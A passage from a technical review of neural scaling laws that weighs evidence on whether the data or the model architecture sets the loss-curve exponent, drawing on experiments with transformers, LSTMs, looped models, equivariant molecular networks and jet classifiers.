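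They conclude that the networks mainly learn the structure of the inputs, regardless of the labels. That supports a role for the data, but it is slightly at odds with Beren's version of the account, in which the objective selects the part of the data that matters. Distinguishing animals from vehicles could have required different features from distinguishing one animal from another, and so produced a different exponent. Perhaps the broad categories depend on much the same features as the narrow ones.

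The noise experiment is harder to interpret. Noise adds variation in every pixel, which could increase the dimension of the inputs and so lower the exponent. It can also make some objects impossible to recognise, which raises the irreducible loss, so a clean comparison of exponents needs a separate irreducible-loss constant for each noise level.

Bahri's group also varied the network's width and depth. The data exponent rose with width up to a critical width, and depended less on depth. The bottleneck account predicts this leveling off, with narrow networks falling below the limit set by the data. But the networks shared a basic design, which could also explain the plateau.

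### Choosing which examples to keep

A researcher can also change a dataset by discarding part of it. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, rank training examples by how useful they are to keep and remove the lowest-ranked ones. They show that with a good enough ranking, error can in theory fall faster than a power law in the number of examples kept, perhaps exponentially. They also observe this faster-than-power-law decline in experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers).

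Hutter's memoriser gives a simple example of how selecting data can change the exponent. Suppose the word at rank k has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). A random sample of D examples contains only about D^(2/3) different words, because most examples repeat common ones, and the error falls as D^(−1/3). If the sample instead contains one example of each of the D most common words, the same learner memorises D words, and its error on text from the same source falls as D^(−1/2).

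The improvement requires pruning a larger fraction of the examples as the pool grows. Finding the 10,000 most common words takes a pool of about a million examples, of which the learner keeps 1%. Finding the million most common takes about a billion examples, of which it keeps 0.1%. If the learner kept a tenth of every pool, the exponent would eventually return to 1/3, because a large pool contains fewer than one different word for every ten examples.

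*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that the usual pruning methods, which select examples by score, can't beat the power law because performance generally drops sharply when they keep 30% of the data or less. This objection doesn't apply to every way of choosing examples, and Sorscher's group had already stressed that their result depends on a good ranking. But it leaves no agreed method for achieving the steeper curve on large datasets.

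Either result means that if the data determines the exponent, "the data" must include the sampling procedure, because two training sets drawn from the same source can have different exponents if one of them avoids repetition.

### Text from simpler sources

TinyStories and WikiText differ in vocabulary, subject, style and length, so comparing them can't show which property matters. Barkeshli and colleagues varied the data more gradually by training transformers on text sampled from a series of progressively simpler language models, including four-, two- and one-layer transformers.

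The model that generates this kind of artificial text assigns a known probability to each token, so researchers can calculate the irreducible loss instead of fitting it. This removes the worst ambiguity in the experiments above. But the generating model has a finite number of parameters, so a large enough student model could in principle reproduce it exactly and have nothing more to learn. An exponent measured on such text therefore describes scaling only before that point, which models trained on natural text may never reach in practice.

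### One loss against another

The largest experiment to compare data with architecture measured a different relation. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and plotted each model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. The points from a given training set-up lay close to a curve of the form

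L_y = E_y + K(L_x − E_x)^κ

Here L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest values that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. The curve barely moved when Llama, a transformer, was replaced with Mamba, or when the model's size, context length, learning rate or schedule changed.

The formula doesn't include parameter count, token count or compute. If Llama's reducible loss on the training source falls with a compute exponent of 0.05 and Mamba's with 0.06, and κ is 1.2 for both, their test losses have compute exponents of 0.060 and 0.072. On a plot of one loss against the other, the two architectures lie on the same curve, but Mamba moves along it faster as compute increases. A shared loss-to-loss curve is therefore compatible with very different scaling exponents. Mayilvahanan and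 colleagues accept this, since they advise practitioners to choose the architecture for its compute scaling.

They also compared models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on new text from the same source | Mean loss on five test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 |
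| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 |

The three training sets, FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile, are large text collections, and the version of The Pile used here excludes copyrighted material. For Llama, replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 raises the mean test loss by 0.74, whereas architectures differ by at most 0.16. About five sixths of that increase comes from the MMLU exam questions, so the average overstates how much the choice of training data affected the other tasks.

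These results do support one assumption of the bottleneck account, that different learners acquire the same features in much the same order. If Mamba had learned grammar first and facts later while Llama did the opposite, models with equal training losses should usually have performed differently on the test tasks. Instead, they mostly performed similarly, even early in training.

As an exception, published models that share one table of weights between input and output did not fall on the curve, though Mayilvahanan's group did not establish that the sharing was the cause. The group also cites work in which models that gain layers during training show a different relationship between loss and test performance. It excluded runs with the older Adam optimiser because most did not converge, so its finding that optimisation has little effect applies only to training that converges.

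### The evaluation data

Comparing training datasets also requires choosing the text on which to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that this choice can reverse the result. They reanalysed existing models trained on C4 or RedPajama, another large text collection, and plotted performance on two tasks against validation loss.

On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the validation text came from C4. When the validation set was code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed better. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the two training sets gave the same trend with C4 as the validation text, but the models trained on C4 looked much better with code as the validation set.

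Each comparison used the same models and task scores, and only the horizontal axis differed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama includes a good deal of source code, while C4's filters removed most of it. A model trained on RedPajama can therefore have a low loss on code without being better at conversation, which makes its score look poor for its loss.

These plots, like those of Mayilvahanan's group, relate performance to loss rather than to compute. Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of the 46 tasks they examined (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. Some of the irregularity may come from the choice of score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead measured the loss on the correct answer, which changes more gradually than the share of questions a model gets right.

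The evaluation data can also affect a scaling exponent, as the ranked-feature model shows. Suppose feature frequencies fall as k^(−(1+a)) in the training text and as k^(−(1+b)) in the test text, with the same ranking in both. The training text determines how many features the model learns, and the test text determines how much the missing ones add to the loss. The data exponent is then b/(1+a), and the parameter exponent is b. With a = 0.5, the data exponent is 0.33 if b is also 0.5, but 0.2 if b is 0.3.

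Models trained on separate corpora with a = 0.4 and a = 0.6 would therefore have parameter exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 when tested on text from their own sources. On a shared test set with b = 0.5, both would have an exponent of 0.5, and a researcher who used only that test set could wrongly conclude that the training data had no effect on the exponent.

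## Changing the architecture of language and vision models while the data stay fixed

According to the exponent claim, changing a model's architecture while keeping its training data fixed should move its loss curve up or down without changing its steepness. Early results were mostly consistent with this. More recent experiments have found differences in steepness, from a large one between transformers and LSTMs to one of about 5% between two kinds of transformer.

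### Early comparisons

In 2017, Hestness's group found equal data exponents for two kinds of recurrent network, but the two designs had much in common. Bansal and colleagues examined architecture and noise in machine translation in 2022, and *Coupled Scaling* summarises their result as data exponents that stayed stable under several interventions.

Kaplan's group found an exception in 2020. LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage about as well as transformers did, but stopped improving on later tokens. A transformer can access every earlier token directly instead of relying on a running summary, so it keeps benefiting from more context. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also measured a steeper scaling curve for transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech sounds, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

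Tay and colleagues (2023) trained several architectures as language models under matched conditions. The scaling curves depended on the architecture, and the ranking of the architectures changed with model size. This change implies that the curves differ in more than their coefficients, unless some architectures were tuned better than others.

For images, Bahri's group varied only the width and depth of one family of networks. Comparing the exponents of two different image architectures would also be difficult because, as Alabdulmohsin's group showed, very different exponents can fit the same runs. Among the recent language experiments, the one by Chen and colleagues uses the remedy from Alabdulmohsin's group, which is to test the fit on a larger run.

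### LSTMs against transformers at small scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the two architectures directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained both on the C4 web text, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each architecture they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, then fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They also fitted the irreducible loss separately for each architecture and always got a value close to 1.9, so they subtracted 1.9 throughout.

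The compute exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, with a fitting uncertainty of at most 0.001. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The exponents imply that this multiplier grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, because 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4.

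Fitting error can't explain a gap this large, but two other differences between the models might explain some of it. First, Gundlach's group made the transformers deeper as they made them wider, but kept the LSTMs at a single layer because a second layer made the LSTM worse and gave it a smaller exponent. Second, the LSTM's gradients reached back only 32 tokens during training, a quarter of each 128-token sequence, which gave it little chance to learn longer connections.

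Gundlach's group also warn that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so there may be a better way to scale them.

The result becomes sensitive to the exponents when they extend it to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOPs. They estimate that all the innovations they studied together had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 by then, mostly by replacing LSTMs with transformers. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, moves that estimate as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

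### A modern recurrent network

xLSTM is a redesign of the LSTM that trains efficiently on long texts. Its cost grows in proportion to the length of the context, whereas the cost of a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with a Llama-style transformer in 672 training runs on the same filtered web text. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Some of the group had designed xLSTM, and they took the training recipe for both architectures from an earlier xLSTM model.

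xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, but the two curves were almost equally steep. Depending on the number of tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer.

Those fits leave out the irreducible loss, so the exponents are slopes of the raw loss. This makes the better model's slope slightly lower, because less of its loss is reducible. Suppose both architectures have an irreducible loss of 1.8, and their losses at some budget are 2.50 and 2.47. The reducible shares are 28% and 27%, so the better model's raw slope would be about 3% lower even if the true exponents were equal. The measured slopes are 2% to 6% lower. The results therefore fit equal exponents well, but they can't exclude a true difference of a few percent in either direction.

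Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's advantage to its way of combining information across tokens, which uses less compute and so leaves more for everything else. At the same compute budget, the compute-optimal xLSTM is larger than the compute-optimal transformer. When they plot loss against model size, the compute-optimal models of both kinds fall close to a single line, so two such models of the same size have about the same loss, whichever architecture they use.

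This is roughly what the exponent claim predicts, since both architectures improve equally with each added parameter but use different amounts of compute. The difference in compute can also affect the slope a little. Attention over a fixed context takes a smaller share of a transformer's compute as the model gets wider, so the transformer's curve could be slightly steeper even if both architectures learn the same things.

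Other designs whose compute grows linearly with context length seem to behave similarly. Beck's group cite Shen and colleagues (2024), whose language models of this kind scaled about as well as transformers, and Poli and colleagues (2024), who improved on transformers by combining the two approaches.

### Three changes to a transformer

Chen and colleagues challenge the usual view that architecture changes only the coefficient. They divide a transformer into three stages: a prelude that processes the input, a core that processes it further, and a coda that produces the prediction. Their eight-block model has two blocks in the prelude and three each in the core and coda. They then change this design in three ways.

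The first change is the boundary operator. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. That total grows as it passes through the network, so later blocks change it by a smaller and smaller fraction. The boundary operator rescales the total to a standard size and adds back some of the prelude's output:

h ← Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the running total, e is the output of the prelude, and α is a weight that Chen's group tunes. The model applies this step before each pass through the core and again before the coda. The step adds almost no computation.

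The second change is looping, in which the model runs the same core more than once. With two passes, the eight-block model executes 11 blocks but stores the weights of only eight. To separate the effect of extra depth from that of shared weights, Chen's group also train an untied version, which uses different weights for each pass and so stores 11 blocks.

Model growth is the third change. Training begins with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through, which raises the number of executed blocks from 11 to 17. If the passes share weights, the switch adds no parameters. In the untied version, the program copies the trained cores at the switch and then trains the copies separately. Chen's group reasons that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so training a deep model from the start spends compute on depth before it is useful.

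### A recipe for each design

They tuned each fixed-depth design in stages. They began with the basic settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, on 1 billion tokens at the eight-block size. Next they found the best number of tokens per parameter at five compute budgets, which was about 5 for the standard transformer, 6 with the boundary operator, and 7 or 8 with growth. Finally, they fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as the model gets larger. For the growth variants, they also had to choose when to add the extra passes.

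The tuning changed the result. Training the boundary-operator model with the standard transformer's settings raised its loss at the eight-block size by 0.0078 and eliminated its advantage in the scaling exponent. Poor tuning can also exaggerate a difference. Keeping each design's original learning rate at every size made the looped and grown models look better than they should have, because the standard transformer's best learning rate falls fastest with size.

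### Compute multipliers

Chen's group trained eight series of models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with budgets from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. The table shows how many times more compute a standard transformer needs to match each variant's loss. The values for the looped model with two passes, and the first value for shared-weight growth, are calculated from the ratios the group reports between variants.

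| Variant | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator and two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator and two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and growth, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator and growth, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gives a constant saving of about 8%, as a better coefficient in the power law would. The boundary operator's multiplier rises with compute, and growth makes it rise faster. Looping by itself adds almost nothing on fresh data, since two passes with shared weights do about as well as the boundary operator with one pass. Separate weights help by roughly the same factor at both budgets.

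Looping is more useful when text is scarce. Chen's group trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens and found that the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as compute increased. Adding loops took 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss they could get from larger models, even with retuned weight decay. They suggest that a model overfits with the parameters it stores, so adding depth without adding parameters is less likely to cause overfitting. With four passes over 250 million tokens, the best number of loops stayed between one and two.

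### The fitted exponents

For the two extremes, Chen's group repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb.

| Training text | Standard transformer | Growth with separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.1113 | 0.1168 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.1095 | 0.1146 |

The two architectures' exponents differ by 0.0055 on the first corpus and 0.0051 on the second. Each FineWeb exponent has a standard error below 0.001, so the FineWeb difference is nearly four times its combined standard error, if the errors are independent. Changing the corpus changes the exponent by only about 0.002, which is hardly more than the error.

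This is close to the four-curve experiment that would separate the effects of architecture and data. The exponents vary more with the architecture than with the text, but one corpus was selected from the other, so the data barely changed. A fairer test would replace the web pages with something like source code or protein sequences.

The changes in slope are also small compared with the differences between studies, so only comparisons within one study can detect them. The standard transformer's compute exponent is 0.111 here, 0.093 in the experiments of Gundlach's group, and about 0.155 in the original Chinchilla fit. Gundlach's group also trained a 2017-style transformer, without later changes to its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, about 4% below their modern transformer's. They treat that gap as negligible, while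 Chen's group treat a gap of about 5% as a change of exponent. These judgements differ partly because of the range of compute each group has in mind, since a 5% gap matters little over a factor of 100 in compute but a good deal over a factor of a million.

A compute exponent combines the parameter and data exponents, so either could have caused the change. Chen's group found that the best number of tokens per parameter did not clearly change with scale. If that ratio is constant and the Chinchilla formula holds, the two exponents must be about equal within each design, and both must have risen by about 5%. That would count against the claim that the dataset determines the data exponent. But the evidence for a constant ratio is weak, because the five compute budgets span only about a factor of five.

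### The shared irreducible loss

The weakest point in this comparison is the irreducible loss, which Chen's group fitted on the standard transformer and reused for every variant on that corpus. Their standard errors therefore don't account for error in the fitted value or for differences in irreducible loss between architectures.

The published losses and exponent imply a reducible loss of roughly 1.3 in the middle of the fitted range. If the grown model's irreducible loss were about 0.06 lower than the standard transformer's, the two exponents would be equal, and the compute multiplier would still rise with scale. A difference of 0.06 is possible because irreducible loss can depend on the architecture. Fitting it separately for each design would allow for such a difference but make each exponent much less certain.

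Either explanation is a problem for the idea that architecture changes only the coefficient. A defender of the bottleneck account would probably accept a lower constant more readily, since it would mean only that the standard transformer can't learn some small part of the structure in the text.

### The 7.4-billion-parameter run

Chen's group tested the fitted law outside its range by training a grown model with separate weights on FineWeb-Edu. Training used 1.23 × 10^21 FLOPs, about eight times the largest budget in the fit, and the model grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. It scored 0.387 on CORE, a collection of 22 language tasks, against a forecast of 0.384.

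GPT-3 13B has a similar estimated CORE score but used almost 20 times as much compute. Chen's group call the comparison only indicative, because the two models were trained on different data and the GPT-3 score comes from a separate evaluation.

The run shows that the grown model's curve continues at least as well as predicted. It is weaker evidence about the gap between the architectures, because no standard transformer was trained at the same budget. The fitted laws give a multiplier of 1.8 there, which corresponds to a reducible loss about 6% lower, or roughly 0.05. The grown model beat its forecast by 0.03, more than half of that difference. The gap would stay as predicted if a standard transformer of that size also beat its forecast by 0.03, but it would be considerably larger if the transformer only matched its forecast. The run also cannot distinguish a higher exponent from a lower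 constant, since the two explanations predict losses within about 0.01 of each other at this budget.

Chen's group also project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, the scale of a modern training run. On FineWeb-Edu, the multiplier is 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs, and the two exponents imply that it grows as C^(1 − 0.1095/0.1146), or about C^0.045, which is a factor of about 1.7 over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. If each exponent has a standard error of 0.001, changing the difference between them by one standard error moves the projection to about 2.3 or 3.1. These projections assume that both power laws hold, with the same irreducible loss, for four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

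### Looping a mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so it can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Researchers disagree about whether this changes the exponent. Krajewski and colleagues (2024) fitted scaling laws that predict a growing advantage over ordinary transformers, as Chen's group report. Gundlach's group, relying on published estimates, instead count mixtures of experts as a constant twofold saving.

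Mixtures of experts also allow a stricter test of looping. If an ordinary transformer loops part of its network while its compute per token stays fixed, it must store fewer parameters. Schwethelm and colleagues (2026) found that looped models perform worse under this constraint. In their fitted law, running a block r times is equivalent to having only r^0.46 separate blocks, so two passes are equivalent to about 1.4 blocks. That deficit might come from the lost parameters rather than from looping itself.

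*SMELT* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, avoids the loss of parameters by adding experts. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, so it executes 18 layers in total. To offset the extra layers, Wang's group reduced the width to 1,056, then raised the number of experts to 288 to recover the lost parameters. They also adjusted the attention heads so that both models need about the same memory when generating text.

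They trained pairs like this at four sizes, up to 54 billion non-embedding parameters, and fitted a separate Chinchilla-style law to each architecture. Both models in each pair were trained on the same tokens. The looped model had a lower loss at every size, and its loss fell faster with compute. On the compute-optimal curve, it needed 6.8% to 18.0% less compute to reach the same loss, equivalent to multipliers of about 1.07 to 1.22.

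This seems to contradict Chen's group, who found that sharing weights alone did not improve the exponent. But *Coupled Scaling* points out that the looped and ordinary models in *SMELT* differ in width, number of experts and attention settings as well as in number of passes, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these differences. The looped model's steeper curve could come from its extra depth, its larger choice of experts, or both. The training text is also private, which makes the result hard to check.

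A researcher could isolate the effect of looping by training an untied model with the same 18 executed layers, width and attention settings, but separate weights for the second pass. The untied model would need fewer experts to match the looped model's total parameter count.

### How well the bottleneck explanation does

A defender of the bottleneck account can explain these results by saying that LSTMs have short memories and that some layers of a deep transformer contribute little to its output. Both explanations are plausible, but they give the account little support unless someone found the bottleneck independently of the exponent.

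Short memory does fairly well on this test as an explanation for the LSTM's lower exponent. Kaplan's group observed it by measuring loss at different positions in a passage, which doesn't require fitting an exponent. In the experiments of Gundlach's group, the training recipe limited gradients to 32 tokens, which anyone could have identified as a fault before seeing a loss curve. Raising the limit to the full 128 tokens would show whether the LSTM's exponent rises from 0.067 towards the transformer's 0.093.

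xLSTM might look like a successful repair, since it is a recurrent network whose loss curve is about as steep as a transformer's. That is encouraging for the account. But the two comparisons used different text, model sizes, context lengths and treatments of the irreducible loss. An experiment that included the old LSTM, xLSTM and a transformer together would show how much of the gap the redesign closes.

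Researchers had already described idle layers, under the name "curse of depth", before Chen's group showed any effect on the exponent. To measure the problem, Chen's group decoded a prediction from the residual stream after each block and recorded the first block whose prediction was reasonably close to the final one. They called that block's position the KL effective depth. If the prediction settles early, the later blocks contribute little.

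At 10^20 FLOPs, the effective depth was 20 blocks for the deeper standard transformer and 24 for the version with the boundary operator, although both execute the same number of blocks. When Chen's group also widened these models at a fixed depth of 11 blocks, the boundary operator still helped, but only by a constant factor. One would expect this if the operator makes use of blocks that would otherwise be wasted, and if the share of wasted blocks grows with depth.

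One comparison doesn't fit the idle-layer explanation. When Chen's group added the boundary operator to the standard transformer without extra passes, its compute multiplier rose from 1.12 to 1.25, but its effective depth hardly changed. They suggest that the benefit appears mainly in deeper models. Alternatively, the measure of effective depth may be too crude, as they admit that it would miss idle blocks in the middle of the network. Until a measure tracks the improvement in both cases, idle layers explain only part of it.

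Model growth is harder to describe as removing a bottleneck. Growing from two passes to four adds about 15% to the average compute per token at every size, so a rising multiplier means that the depth added late in training helps larger models more. Chen's group think that deeper networks have a larger share of depth they can't use early in training. As evidence, they point out that adding the passes too early or too late raises the loss, and that the grown model reaches an effective depth of 36 blocks. But nobody measured beforehand how much depth a model could use at each stage of training and then predicted the improvement in the exponent.

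If the defender accepts all of these as bottlenecks, the standard transformer had a bottleneck too. Beren suggested that the transformer might be the first member of a universality class, in which case an exponent measured on it would be a natural estimate of the limit set by the data. But with hidden waste that grows with depth, the transformer's compute exponent is only a lower bound on that limit. Chen's group expect that growing a model in more stages, or growing its width or context during training, might raise the exponent again. Such a result would support the defender's account much more if someone had already calculated from the text where the increases should stop.

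## Tasks where an architecture that fits the problem has a steeper exponent

In the language experiments above, changing the architecture raised the compute exponent by at most about 40%, and usually by much less. Larger differences appear in tasks where researchers know part of the problem's structure in advance and can build it into the network, most clearly in chemistry.

### Forces between atoms

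An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns their energy. Its slope gives the force on each atom, which chemists use to simulate how molecules move. Quantum-mechanical methods calculate both accurately but slowly, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them.

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network obeys this rule whatever its weights are, while an unconstrained network has to learn it from examples.

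Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared one unconstrained network with three that respect rotational symmetry. They trained the networks on up to 34 million molecules, containing about 920 million atoms, and used each molecule once. All four networks pass messages between nearby atoms, but the messages carry different geometric information. The unconstrained network uses the raw directions from each atom to its neighbours. EGNN uses vectors that rotate with the molecule, and GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms. eSEN uses higher-order quantities, which describe finer angular patterns. For example, the vectors to two neighbours on opposite sides of an atom cancel out, but a second-order quantity still records the line they lie on.

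| Network | Data exponent (95% interval) | Parameter exponent | Compute exponent | Millions of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 (0.30–0.37) | 0.28 | 0.142 | 0.2–79 |
| EGNN | 0.39 (0.38–0.40) | 0.39 | 0.173 | 0.2–63 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 (0.44–0.54) | 0.52 | 0.255 | 0.3–8.3 |
| eSEN | 0.75 (0.66–0.89) | 0.82 | 0.403 | 0.4–3.7 |

On the fitted compute curves, the unconstrained network needs about 15 times as much compute as eSEN to reach a loss of 0.6, and about 90 times as much to reach 0.4. Equivariant networks often use hardware less efficiently, but the unconstrained network's curve was still the shallowest when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training in GPU-hours. The fitted irreducible loss was close to zero for every network, so a missing constant is unlikely to explain the gap.

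The dimension of the data doesn't explain the steeper exponent well either. The average molecule here has 27 atoms and so 81 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension, so removing three of 81 dimensions would raise it by about 4%. Even if the molecules varied along only ten dimensions, removing three would raise it by 43%, but the parameter exponent nearly triples between the unconstrained network and eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry probably does more than reduce the dimension, and that the field needs a theory of what else it does.

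### Is rotation the cause?

The four networks differ in more than their treatment of rotation. GemNet-OC passes messages that involve four atoms instead of two, and uses a larger neighbourhood around each atom. The eSEN models span less than a tenfold range of sizes, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped when a single GPU ran out of memory. They tuned the learning rate and batch size of the other three networks at about one million parameters, and took eSEN's settings from earlier work.

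A comparison between two versions of eSEN avoids most of these problems. Raising the highest order of the model's geometric quantities from two to four made its compute exponent steeper. Both versions are rotation-equivariant, so the improvement must come from the more detailed description of angles.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to give the unconstrained network the symmetry without changing its design. In one test, they added a term to the objective that penalised errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the parameter exponent fell, but the compute exponent stayed the same, and each training step took six times as much compute. In another, they trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Randomly rotating the molecules prevented the network from overfitting and restored its usual compute exponent of 0.14.

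Averaging the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations of each molecule made them more consistent between orientations, but it lowered the loss only slightly and left the parameter exponent unchanged. If inconsistency were the main source of the network's error, averaging should have helped much more. I read this as evidence that the equivariant networks learn better descriptions of the atoms' surroundings, and that consistency is a small part of their advantage.

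### Six classifiers for particle jets

Particle colliders produce jets, sprays of particles travelling in roughly the same direction. Batson and Kahn (2025), in *Scaling laws in jet classification*, trained six classifiers to distinguish jets that began with a top quark from more ordinary ones. All six used the same 1.2 million simulated jets, though one was too slow to train on more than 35,000 of them.

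The classifiers describe a jet in three ways. Energy flow polynomials are numbers calculated from the particles' energies and the angles between them, and Batson and Kahn used 313 of them. The energy mover's distance measures the work needed to rearrange one jet's energy into another's. Linearised optimal transport is much faster to compute, and approximates a similar distance by assigning each jet a point in ordinary space.

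| Classifier | Description of the jet | Data exponent, no constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Energy mover's distance | 0.105 ± 0.003 |
| Neural network | Linearised optimal transport | 0.101 ± 0.004 |
| Nearest neighbours | Linearised optimal transport | 0.078 ± 0.002 |
| Neural network | Energy flow polynomials | 0.064 ± 0.004 |
| Logistic regression | Energy flow polynomials | 0.063 ± 0.001 |
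| Nearest neighbours | Energy flow polynomials | 0.037 ± 0.001 |

The ranking of the classifiers by loss changed five times as the training set grew, so a comparison at one size could have favored a different classifier. But these exponents are slopes of the raw loss. When Batson and Kahn included a constant in the fits for the two neural networks, the exponent was 0.31 with energy flow polynomials and 0.19 with optimal transport, which reverses their order. The fitted constants were 0.19 and 0.13, respectively. Each description discards different information about the jet, so their irreducible losses should differ, and this could explain some of the changes in ranking.

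The constant also affects a test of the solvable model from Maloney's group, which predicts that a steeper spectrum in the data gives a steeper loss curve. The energy flow polynomials have a much steeper spectrum than the optimal-transport description. Batson and Kahn report that the slopes without a constant contradict the prediction. With a constant, however, the two neural networks' exponents are in the predicted order. Adding a constant gave much poorer fits for the other four classifiers, so the jets are weaker evidence than the molecules that the exponent itself depends on the learner.

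### A language with a known grammar

In their 2025 work on artificial languages, Cagnetta and colleagues calculated in advance how two architectures should scale. One of their languages starts from a single symbol and replaces every symbol with a pair at each of four levels, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. Each level has a vocabulary of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four equally likely replacement pairs that no other symbol can produce. The model has to predict the last token from the other 15.

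Learning one more level of this grammar doubles the context the model can use and cuts the reducible loss to about a quarter. To learn a level, a model has to discover which pairs stand for the same hidden symbol, which it can do because those pairs have the same correlation with the last token. The further apart two symbols are in the tree, the weaker their correlation, and each extra link between them quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it.

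For a transformer, one more level of the tree adds two links to the path, one up and one down. The transformer therefore needs 16 times as much data to cut the reducible loss to a quarter, which gives a data exponent of 0.5.

A convolutional network applies the same weights to every pair at a given level. Once it has learned the pairs near the last token, where correlations are strongest, it can recognise the same pairs anywhere in the sequence. It can then correlate the last token with the hidden symbols themselves, which removes the downward link. One more level needs only four times as much data, so its exponent is 1. More generally, if each symbol has m possible replacements and the grammar uses a fraction f of all possible groups, the two exponents are

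- log(1/f) / (2 log m) for the transformer
- log(1/f) / log m for the convolutional network

The measured curves agreed with these formulas for several choices of vocabulary and number of replacements. Cagnetta's group also trained a network that looks at the same local groups as the convolutional network but uses separate weights at each position. It matched the convolutional network for the first two levels, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Sharing weights therefore seems to account for the steeper exponent, while looking only at local groups gives an early advantage. Training the transformer with Adam instead of SGD shifted its curve without changing its slope, so the optimiser wasn't responsible for the difference in exponents.

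The convolutional network fit the task unusually well, with one layer for each level of the grammar and filters that covered exactly one group. The transformer was simplified to attention layers only. Even so, the two networks followed different power laws on the same data, and the theory predicted both exponents. This contradicts the exponent claim unless the transformer counts as bottlenecked.

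### An exponent for each pair of task and learner

These results suggest that the exponent depends on both the task and the learner. *Coupled Scaling* presents a calculation that shows how this could work. The paper is a single-author preprint by Jie Wang, who discloses help from ChatGPT and Claude with tasks such as literature searches, code and statistical checks. It doesn't test its rule experimentally, but the rule follows from the earlier calculation about features, in different notation.

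Suppose that missing the part of the correct function at rank j costs a loss proportional to j^(−b), with b greater than 1, and that a learner with budget N has learned every part up to rank J, which grows as N^ρ. The exponent is then

α = ρ(b − 1)

The task determines b, and ρ measures how quickly the learner completes the ranking. With b = 1.6, a learner with ρ = 1 has an exponent of 0.6, and one with ρ = 0.25 has an exponent of 0.15 on the same data. To halve its reducible loss, the learner with ρ = 1 needs about three times the budget, and the one with ρ = 0.25 needs about 100 times. In the artificial grammar, the convolutional network's ρ is twice the transformer's.

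Wang adds a condition to the earlier calculation. The rule holds if a fixed share of the parts just beyond the first gap is also missing. Otherwise a learner might miss one early part and still know most of the later ones, so J would understate what it has learned. The missing part alone adds about J^(−b) to the loss, which falls as N^(−0.4) when b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25. The exponent can therefore lie between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on what the learner knows beyond the gap.

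Nobody has measured ρ for the molecular networks, so the rule is only a possible explanation for their exponents. The value of ρ may depend on training as well as architecture, since feature learning can change which parts of a task a network learns easily.

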